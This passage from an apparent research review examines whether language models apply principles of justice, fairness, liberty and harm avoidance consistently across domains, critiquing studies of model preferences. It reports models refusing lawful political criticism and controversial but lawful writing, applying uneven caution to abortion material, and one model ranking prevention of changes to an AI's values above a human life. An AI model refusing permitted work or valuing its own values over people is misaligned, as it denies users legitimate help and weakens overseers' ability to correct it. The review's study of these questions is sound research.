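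Justice had the highest win rate in every model, ranging from 57 percent for Qwen3 14B to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Random answers would give 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues report 357 responses to justice cases from the GPT models they pooled. If these were the three commercial GPT models, there were 119 justice cases, and the 95 percent interval for a win rate of 57 percent is about 48 to 66 percent. Qwen's win rate may therefore be due to chance, though the rates near 70 percent very probably are not.

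The study also divided justice into four kinds: priority for the neediest, equity (correcting for barriers such as distance or language), equality, and the greatest overall benefit. Equality was the most common kind among the justice options that models chose. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models favor equal distribution over need.

That conclusion depends heavily on how the paper defines equality. The definition covers whether very expensive therapies, costing perhaps $2 million a year, are justifiable when they consume a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses to spend $2 million on one patient may be applying a principle of equal shares, but it may also be maximizing overall benefit, on the grounds that the money would save more lives elsewhere. The cases set justice against autonomy or beneficence, so they never directly tested whether a model prefers equality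 or need. Equality may also have come first partly because more cases included an equality option.

The models' values also seemed to change depending on who was making the decision. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. But the values in conflict also differed between committee and individual cases. Of the 357 responses to justice cases, 324 concerned committees and only 6 concerned individuals. The alternative to autonomy was therefore usually justice in the committee cases and beneficence or nonmaleficence in the individual ones. The models generally chose justice over autonomy, and autonomy over beneficence. A model with that fixed ranking would reject autonomy in most committee cases and choose it in many individual ones without changing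 its principles.

### One vignette in three specialties

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) came closer to matched cases. In its vignette, two patients need the same scarce treatment. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behavior, while Patient B smoked. The model can treat A, treat B or decide at random. The researchers used the same vignette for a kidney transplant, lung cancer treatment and a hip replacement. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations.

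In an earlier study of the kidney case, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The models did so 16 percent of the time, and chose Patient A in 12 percent of lung cases and 23 percent of hip cases. Most of them decided at random in nearly every run. The models rated Patient B almost exactly as responsible for the unhealthy behavior as people did (4.43 versus 4.42 out of 5), but they rated letting that behavior affect the decision as more unfair (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

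As a group, the models applied much the same rule in all three specialties, that patients have an equal claim to treatment whatever they did in the past. This is the best evidence in these studies that a principle can hold when the setting changes. But all three settings are medical, and the same models might still deny unemployment benefits to someone who lost a job through misconduct.

There were exceptions. In the kidney case, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never decided at random. Claude Haiku without reasoning decided at random in every kidney and lung trial, but gave the hip replacement to Patient A in 85 percent of trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also without reasoning, chose Patient A in 33 percent of kidney trials and 73 percent of hip trials. If the averages weight all 19 configurations equally, these two changes account for 6.6 points of the seven-point rise in choices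 of Patient A between the kidney and hip cases.

Claude Haiku may have had a good reason for the change. Smoking contributes to kidney disease and lung cancer, but in the hip vignette it didn't cause the patient's arthritis and only makes recovery harder. A model that held smokers responsible for their illness should have been harsher in the kidney and lung cases, but Haiku was harsher in the hip case. Its answers fit a different rule: decide at random unless the treatment is likely to work better for one patient. An investigator could test this by telling the model that both patients would recover equally well. If it follows that rule, it should go back to deciding at random.

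Responsibility affected some decisions. In the kidney experiment, models without reasoning chose Patient A 37.4 percent of the time when B had known about the risk, but 12.6 percent when B had no access to that information. People's decisions changed much less.

### Dividing goods and money

An economic test shows that "fair" can mean many different things. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 a list of people, some items, and the value each person placed on each item, then asked for the fairest division.

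In one of their examples, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. There are at least three defensible divisions:

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values received | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 (item 2 goes to waste) | 35 and 35 | Equal satisfaction |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The best result for whoever ends up worse off |
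| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total value |

People in an earlier experiment often chose equal satisfaction, even when it meant wasting something. In one problem, 32.6 percent of people proposed the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude both picked the equal one more than 80 percent of the time. The two models may therefore have preferred equality but failed to find the equal division without a menu. Their explanations suggest this too, because the models tended to hand out items one by one to whoever valued them most and often compared numbers incorrectly. This doesn't explain the results for Gemini and Llama, which picked the equal option in less than 2 percent of responses even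 with a menu.

Only the menu results can be compared with the medical studies, which also used menus. GPT-4o often chose an option labeled "equality" in both the rare-disease study and the economic study. But in the rare-disease study the label meant limiting what a health system spends on one patient, while in the economic study it meant leaving everyone equally satisfied. Choosing randomly between two patients reflects a third sense of equality, because both have the same chance even though one ends up with nothing.

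These conceptions of fairness can conflict. In one test, the recipients all placed the same values on the items, and the models also had money to distribute. Every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, although only an unequal split would have left everyone equally well off. None of these studies gave a model the same conflict, with the same options, in both a hospital and a workplace, so they can't show whether a model keeps to one conception of fairness.

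### Freedom to choose in seven professional domains

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) covers a much wider range, with 366,120 forced choices by eight models in seven domains, including healthcare, criminal justice and defense. Most of these choices are about which evidence or sources a model trusts. Of the main responses, 113,400 are about values. In these, the models choose between two of the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The value closest to liberty is self-direction, which Lee defines as independent thought and action and the freedom to choose.

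The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 chose each of five values when it was one of the two options.

| Value | All domains | Healthcare | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 64.3% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Security | 77.7% | 68.4% | 84.4% |
| Conformity | 43.8% | 33.8% | 60.0% |
| Hedonism | 28.2% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| Power | 5.3% | 2.5% | 11.9% |

In healthcare, self-direction was 8.5 points above its overall figure and security was 9.3 points below, which put self-direction ahead and reversed their overall order. In defense, security led by about 40 points. Most of the other models also gave self-direction a low win rate in defense, down to 22.5 percent for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, at 74.1 percent, close to its overall 76.9 percent. But Grok's figure in education was 91.9 percent, so its preference for self-direction also varied by domain.

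The two shifts in healthcare could have occurred without Claude Haiku choosing self-direction over security more often. Every choice has one winner and one loser, so the ten values' win rates must average about 50 percent, and a large rise in one lowers others. Hedonism rose by 21 points in healthcare, perhaps because the model gave more weight to patients' quality of life. Security could have lost more often to hedonism and other values instead of to self-direction. Only direct contests between security and self-direction can settle this, and they make up one ninth of each value's contests.

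A more serious problem is that the models wrote their own dilemmas. Lee specified the domain, the two values, the severity and the deadline, and the model then invented a situation and decided it. For healthcare, it might have invented a patient refusing an operation, and for defense, an officer ignoring an order. A model that followed the liberty rule perfectly would side with the patient, who mainly risks their own life, but would have no reason to side with the officer, who may risk other people's. Its win rate for self-direction would then be lower in defense than in healthcare. Claude Haiku's 29-point difference could therefore reflect a consistent principle or a lapse. Lee hasn't released the scenario texts, so outside researchers can't check which is more likely.

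The choices were fairly stable. Each model wrote five dilemmas for every combination of conditions, and depending on the model, all five choices favored the same value 57.4 to 69.2 percent of the time. Random choices would all match only 6.25 percent of the time. At least three of the five choices agreed in every case, but that is true of any five answers to a two-way question, so it is not the confirmation of genuine preferences that Lee takes it to be.

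### Personal freedom, economic freedom and speech

Published research seems to contain no direct comparisons of personal and economic liberty like the drug and loan cases. The closest evidence is again indirect. For example, *POW* (2025) places GPT-5-mini by default at -6.2 on an economic scale and -6.3 on a social one, which is clearly left-wing economically and liberal socially. As with other questionnaire results, either a principle or a habit of giving left-wing answers could explain this.

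Questionnaires may be a poor guide to a model's behavior. In *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), 17 models often gave authoritarian answers to psychological questionnaires but were much less authoritarian in realistic writing tasks.

There is more evidence about free speech, and some of it compares similar requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material, such as flyers and poems, that criticized governments and leaders. It found the models more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as the repressive group, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as the permissive one. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of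 fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

This is close to the template method, because the request stays much the same while the target changes. A model following the rule that people may criticize any ruler should write all the pamphlets. It could have a relevant reason to refuse if the user lived in Thailand, where insulting the king is a serious crime, but that reason wouldn't apply to a user in London. This result is harder to explain as a principled exception than most differences in this field. Still, each group has only five countries, so one or two unusually high refusal rates could account for much of the gap. The causes are also unknown. Training data from a censored press or a developer's deliberate choice could produce this pattern.

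The Board varied the target of the criticism but kept the subject the same. There is much less evidence comparing different subjects. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play, every model supported free speech but disapproved of teaching gender theory in elementary schools. These positions are compatible if the rule protects what citizens say but lets the public decide what its schools teach. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025), models' average scores on free speech against social harmony were all within 0.16 of zero, while their scores on LGBTQ+ inclusion were all at least 0.65 from zero. The models took a much clearer side on inclusion than on free speech, although both issues involve personal freedom. However, inclusion also involves equality, so a model could have reached its position without relying on liberty.

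Refusals to write about controversial subjects have become less common. An early report by the Future of Free Speech project, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, found that most chatbots refused more than 40 percent of prompts asking for controversial but lawful speech. The chatbots would often argue one side of a subject but not the other. The project's later test of eight chatbots, announced in *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), found that outright refusals were rare, but it also found modest evidence that models sometimes added arguments against what the user had asked for. A study that counts only refusals would miss that kind of unequal treatment.

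### Do similar harms get similar caution?

Most evidence about harm avoidance also comes from refusals, but models refuse for many reasons other than harm. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked six models for their opinion on pineapple as a control question with nothing at stake. When the prompt gave no information about the user, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma refused 89 to 97 percent of the time. Claude almost always answered the pineapple question but refused to take a position on Catalan independence 96 percent of the time. These refusals show when a model avoids giving an opinion, which is different from avoiding harm.

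Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, measured refusals instead of asking models for opinions. Every two weeks, they asked models to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent.

GPT-4.1 refused to repeat pages much more often than GPT-5, but 69.8 percent of its refusals mentioned length, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1 percent of pages. Length may not have been the real reason in every case, so it is unclear whether to exclude these refusals when comparing the models' caution. For example, GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

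Refusal rates for some topics changed suddenly. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. Each topic had only about ten pages, so a few pages could change the rate sharply. GPT-5's increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion."

Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending GPT-4.1 some of the requests 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. Either the model had changed since then or a single check had given a misleading answer. The repeated runs make it more likely that the model really became more cautious about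 abortion, but they don't explain why. The change coincided with a Texas bill on abortion medication, but the two may be unrelated.

GPT-5's stated objections to the two abortion pages were dangerous procedural details and medical instructions or dosages. These objections apply equally to a page that gives the dose of a painkiller. If GPT-5 would repeat the painkiller page, and a mistake with either drug would be equally dangerous, its caution about abortion would need another justification. The study can't show whether this is the case because it selected pages by social issue, not by potential harm.

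Other results suggest that refusals often depend on something other than harm. DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of the same pages. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged a page about Joe Biden's family because it described a fatal car crash. Violence accounted for 81.5 percent of everything the filter flagged, including many historical and educational pages. Such a filter flags descriptions of harm whether or not repeating them could hurt anyone.

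The tone of models' refusals also varies by topic. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 23 percent of refusals about sex-related crimes expressed solidarity or empathy, compared with 8 percent of those about hate. This may be appropriate because a user asking about a sexual crime may be a victim. The paper also found that responses to self-harm requests were more judgmental than clinical guidance recommends, which is harder to defend.

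A proper test of harm avoidance would hold the danger constant. An investigator could ask a model for instructions on rewiring a house, fasting for two weeks and taking an abortion drug, and say in each request that following them kills one person in 100,000. Each request should also say that the instructions are easy to find elsewhere, and describe this in the same words, because refusing prevents less harm when the user can look them up. If the model still refused only one request, the size of the risk couldn't be the reason.

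### The 78 percent contradiction rate

Nokhiz and colleagues reported a contradiction rate of 78 percent for one scenario under one ethical theory, so the figure does not apply to language models in general. In the scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The theory is deontology, which judges an action by moral rules and duties. Across the three models, seven of the nine pairs of responses compared counted as contradictory.

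The full study covered four scenarios and two other theories: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express. The table shows how many of the nine pairs counted as contradictory in each combination.

| Theory | Lying to the mother | Funding libraries | Funding a hospital program | Firing an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
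| Deontology | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

That makes 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18 percent. The paper reports averages of 22 percent for utilitarianism and about 14 percent for virtue ethics, but its detailed results give 19 and 8 percent.

The three models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all much smaller than the leading commercial models, so their mistakes may not be a good guide to the systems most people use. Each scenario also had only three prompts, so one odd response can affect two of the three pairs and raise a model's contradiction rate for that scenario from zero to 67 percent.

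The prompts weren't equivalent, either, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe the variants as differing only in surface phrasing. Two prompts about the mother include the question "Is this morally correct?" In one, "this" refers to lying, which is described as violating a universal duty. In the other, it refers to telling her the truth, which is criticized as rigid rule-following.

The utilitarian prompts about libraries supply different facts. In one, funding small rural branches would bring huge benefits to people with no alternative. In another, spreading the money evenly would overwhelm busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian verdict should depend on these facts, so an AI system that changed its verdict between the prompts would be applying the theory correctly and consistently.

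The translation into logic causes further trouble. Gemini-based agents and human annotators turned each response into formal statements. In one worked example about the mother, Llama's first response says that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. Its second says that the choice depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on long-term consequences. In simplified form, the translation is:

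- First response: the choice is right if and only if B.
- Second response: the choice is right if and only if C.

Together, these statements imply that B and C are either both true or both false. Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent because B and C don't mean the same thing, but the two statements can both be true, so they don't contradict each other. For example, "the shop opens if and only if it is Monday" and "the shop opens if and only if Anna is working" are both true if the shop opens every Monday and no other day, and Anna works on exactly those days.

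The example about firing an employee has a similar problem. One response says dismissal may be the only right option if the company allows no exceptions to its policy. The other says the manager should explore alternatives before deciding. The researchers find a contradiction because they assume that upholding the policy means not exploring alternatives. But a manager could explore the alternatives, find that the policy rules them all out, and dismiss the employee.

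Some of the 19 contradictions may still be real, and logic is a reasonable tool for finding them. It would work better if the models gave simpler answers. An investigator could present the same facts each time and ask whether each action is required, permitted or forbidden. If a model called the lie permitted in one answer and forbidden in another, the conflict would be clear without translating a paragraph into logic.

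## Testing whether a model's values form one ordering

A model that allows the drug and bans the loan may be applying the same trade-offs to both. Suppose it values the freedom to choose at 10 units in every domain and supports a ban only if the ban prevents a larger expected loss. If it puts the expected loss at 6 units for the drug and 14 for the loan, it will allow the drug and ban the loan. These decisions break the liberty rule, under which the size of a risk to oneself never justifies a ban, but they both follow from the same values. Those values should also lead the model to ban a drug with an expected loss of 14 units and allow a loan with an expected loss of 6.

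The hypothesis that a model ranks every outcome in one ordering is stronger than the claim that it holds one principle, because the ordering covers everything the model cares about. If the hypothesis is true, the ordering explains the apparent shifts between domains. A large study in 2025 supported the hypothesis, but several studies in 2026 found that the ordering is less stable than it looked.

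### Fitting one scale to many choices

A model's values form one ordering only if its preferences are transitive. Suppose a city can afford one new project, and a model prefers a clinic to a library and a library to a park. It should then prefer the clinic to the park. If it picks the park instead, its choices form a cycle, and no set of scores can represent them, because the clinic would have to score higher than the library, the library higher than the park, and the park higher than the clinic.

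Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. They asked each model which of the two states of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally.

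They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Models don't always repeat their answers, so each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose x half the time.

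The fitted numbers predicted comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from a model choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

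The function also gives exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for quantity N of each good. If the curves for lives saved in two countries both have a slope of 1, but b is 2.3 higher for the first country, one life there is worth as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, they estimated that roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. None of the model's answers stated that rate, and its answer to a direct question might contradict it.

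Newer models' preferences also fit one scale well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out comparisons. Accuracy was lowest for policies, at 92.1 percent.

A good fit between a model's policy choices and a single scale doesn't show that the model applies a principle, because a loyal partisan's choices could fit one just as well.

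### Making one feature stronger

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar set a harder test based on monotonicity, the rule that improving an option should never make someone less likely to choose it. For example, a model that prefers slightly cleaner air to a new park should also prefer much cleaner air to that park. If it picks the park over much cleaner air but prefers much cleaner air to slightly cleaner air, its choices form a cycle.

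Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven levels along which one feature improved. They kept 100 ladders after human reviewers looked for faults and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the levels. Each model then compared every level with 30 other statements. It made each comparison 20 times, with the order of the two options reversed in half of them.

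This gave 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve passes if no win rate is lower than the one before it. For example, a curve with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent passes, but it would fail if the fifth were 45 instead of 65. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend, which a curve can have despite small dips.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
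|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two levels of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one at least 99 percent of the time, with or without reasoning. Its choices were inconsistent with that order only when it compared the levels with something else.

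The test is very strict, because a curve has six steps and fails if the win rate drops at any of them. If drops were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 41.3 percent would mean a drop at about 14 percent of steps, and 58.6 percent would mean a drop at about 9 percent. GPT-5.4 therefore responded in the right direction most of the time, even though many of its curves failed.

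The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model may sensibly prefer all seven levels to an asteroid impact, but then we can't tell from its answers how it responds to the feature. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at least 22 percent of curves must have passed without a significant upward trend (80.1 - 58.0). Reasoning raised the pass rate of all four models in the table but made upward trends less common, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

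The results for personal freedom would matter most for a test of the liberty rule. This category had the lowest average pass rates, 38 percent without reasoning and 39 percent with it, compared with 68 and 89 percent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about freedom in their training text. But only three of the 100 ladders covered personal freedom, so a few awkward sentences could explain the low rates.

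Models choose more reliably when one option is clearly better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested economic choices and found that models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, meaning they favored a gamble with at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of payoff. They were less reliable when options were nearly identical, and tended to pick one based on its position.

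Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence rises with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. They speculate that training small models on the output of larger ones makes the small ones more coherent. However, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Both findings could be right. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and coherence could rise steeply from models that small to competent ones without rising much further.

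### Putting the same choice inside a task

Users rarely ask a model which outcomes it prefers, but they often ask it to write something, which involves making choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when it is writing. Five models compared every pair from a list of 50 outcomes in five contexts: a direct question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could reason briefly about the task before choosing.

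The broad ordering stayed the same across contexts. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, and an outcome moved by 2.5 places out of 50. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the list included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which would be far apart in any sensible ranking.

Within categories, the order was less stable. About 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events moved least, by 1.4 places on average, while outcomes about animals and human lives moved about twice as far. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

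The exchange rates between outcomes also shifted across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five contexts. They then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the result was 2.47, averaged across the models. A model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in one context might therefore value it almost five times as much in a different context. Llama 8B was the most consistent model, at 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least consistent, at 3.68.

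The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five estimates, so random noise alone would push it above 1. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The ratios also divide one utility by another, unlike Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which equate quantities of two goods. A ratio of utilities is very unstable when the second utility is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs shifted by a factor of more than 100.

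Another of their experiments gives better evidence that context matters. Models ranked 15 countries on traits such as having cooler people. For Llama 70B, changing the task altered the choices significantly in 37 percent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 percent and changing the temperature in 5 percent, which is about what chance would produce.

A model with fixed values could choose differently when writing a Reddit post because it predicts what the user wants the post to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions about the user. In both cases, a user who asks for a school essay on loan caps gets the changed verdict. But an investigator who wants to know the model's own position should ask for it explicitly in every context, for example in a note to the user after the essay.

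### Ranking seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity with acts that were closer in seriousness. Each act was a short description of wrongdoing that violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A set contained one act for each principle, and the model had to say which act was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. Five models judged six sets, ranging from the most to the least serious acts, with the options in both orders, which gives 60 choice sets.

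Instead of asking repeatedly, Wasson and colleagues read the probability that the model gave to each answer. They compared the probabilities in each set with three standards:

- **One ranking, weakly held.** For every pair, the model gives at least a 50 percent probability to the answer that the ranking implies. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard.
- **One ranking, decisively held.** The probability is at least 90 percent for every pair. Only 8 sets met this standard, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.
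- **A mixture of rankings.** The model behaves as if it draws one of several rankings at random each time it answers. This fitted 13 sets.

Random choices would almost never meet even the weakest standard. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible ways to decide 21 pairs, about one in 400, follow a ranking. The models' choices were therefore highly structured, even when they didn't form a complete ordering.

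Some of that structure came from the layout of the questions. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed. A habit of picking the first option could cause such a reversal. If the questions always listed the acts in the same sequence, a model with that habit would produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the options would reverse it. Transitive answers may therefore reflect no moral judgment.

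The models also had to answer without reasoning first, because the researchers couldn't extract the probabilities otherwise. Reasoning improved the pass rates of all the GPT-5.4 models in Ajayi and colleagues' test, so it might help here too.

The study provides little direct evidence about policy. Its examples of liberty violations include a man who stops his wife from leaving home and a father who insists that his son become an airline pilot. A model could condemn both men and still favor strict drug laws.

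### How averaging creates an ordering

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 choice sets, a clear ranking emerged for four of the five models. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. The averages also fitted a mixture of rankings, although Gemini's choices had not fitted one in any single set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets.

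An invented example with three acts shows how this can happen. For each pair of acts, the table gives the probability that a model judges the first worse than the second.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In set 1, the model judges cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. In set 2, it reverses all three judgments. Each set forms a cycle, so neither has an ordering. Averaging the sets cancels out the cycles and produces an ordering, with cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad.

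An average ranking can still describe a real tendency, but in this study that tendency may not concern principles. People had rated the violations of physical care as more serious than the violations of loyalty in every set, so a model that responded only to how serious each act was would tend to produce the same average ranking.

The same problem can affect audits across policy domains. An auditor who averages a model's answers about drugs, loans and speech could conclude that the model ranks liberty above security, even though it doesn't rank them that way in any of the three domains. The auditor should therefore look for an ordering within each domain before combining the answers.

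### Why one scale fits so well

These results are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each study changed.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The list of outcomes and the bare question | Which two outcomes the model compared |
| Ajayi and colleagues | The statement on the other side of the choice | The strength of one feature |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The two outcomes | The task around the choice |
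| Wasson and colleagues | The seven acts in a set | Which two acts the model compared, and their order |

Mazeika et al. and Wasson et al. both looked for a ranking of a fixed list, but the items on Mazeika et al.'s list differed much more from one another. An inaccurate scale can put an elephant, a dog and a mouse in the right order and still fail with three mice. Many comparisons between policy domains involve similarly small differences, because the investigator matches the drug and loan cases for severity.

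The studies also treat position effects differently. If a model picks option A in both orders of a given pair, Mazeika and colleagues average the two results and record the model as indifferent. They support this by showing that averaging helps the fitted utilities predict held-out comparisons. This is a good reason to average when two outcomes are nearly equal in value. But averaging also means that fitted utilities can look orderly even when the model's answer to an individual question, which is what a user sees, depends on the order of the options.

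*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around one ordering could explain such inconsistencies. When the noise is independent and the same for every option, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The paper found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which rules out one ordering with uniform noise. The result doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows a different amount of noise for each option, and a large amount for A can lower its win rate against C.

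A model could have several orderings because it can play several characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple predictor trained on the internal activity of two open models could predict which tasks they would choose. Strengthening the corresponding pattern of activity strongly affected which task the models completed. The study cautions, however, that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted. If a Reddit post and a school essay bring out somewhat different personas, each persona could have its own fairly coherent ordering.

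### Predicting a verdict in a new domain

A fitted utility function assigns numbers only to the outcomes on its list. When Mazeika and colleagues held out some comparisons, the outcomes in them generally also appeared in comparisons used for the fit. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons therefore shows how well the function predicts new pairings of familiar outcomes, which is much easier than predicting a verdict on loans from verdicts on drugs and gambling.

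Predictions also get worse when the kind of question changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when asked directly about their preferences than when playing strategic games.

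Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted preferences affect how well a model works. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the texts written for a high-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so the models were capable of better work. The preferences may still affect other kinds of behavior, since *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on the recipient.

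Some models' choices are also easier to predict than others'. Tim, a researcher posting on the Alignment Forum, ranked 3,302 values for each model using 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other. The rankings correctly predicted 88.1 percent of the held-out comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a small test with 20 pairs of values, the rankings also did better than chance at predicting how four of the more predictable models would behave in longer conversations. An investigator might therefore be able to predict one model's verdicts across domains but not another's.

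A direct test of the single-ordering hypothesis would leave out a whole domain. The investigator could start by asking the model which losses are equally bad. If the model rates addiction and bankruptcy as equally bad, the investigator then raises the risk of addiction in the drug cases from one in a thousand to one in two and notes the risk at which the model starts to support a ban. This also tests monotonicity, because support for the ban should never fall as the risk rises.

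If a model applies the same trade-offs to drugs and loans, and it starts to ban drugs at a risk of one in ten, it should start to ban loans at about the same risk of bankruptcy. The investigator should write this prediction down before asking about loans, then test it with both direct questions and tasks such as writing an essay. If the model consistently bans loans at one in fifty, its views on freedom and loss can't explain both verdicts, so it must be responding to something else about loans.

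## Judging whether a difference between domains is justified

Suppose a model is stricter about loans than about drugs even when the risks match. The difference may be justified. One way to test this is to identify how the cases differ, state that as a rule that mentions neither domain, and check whether the model follows the rule in a third domain.

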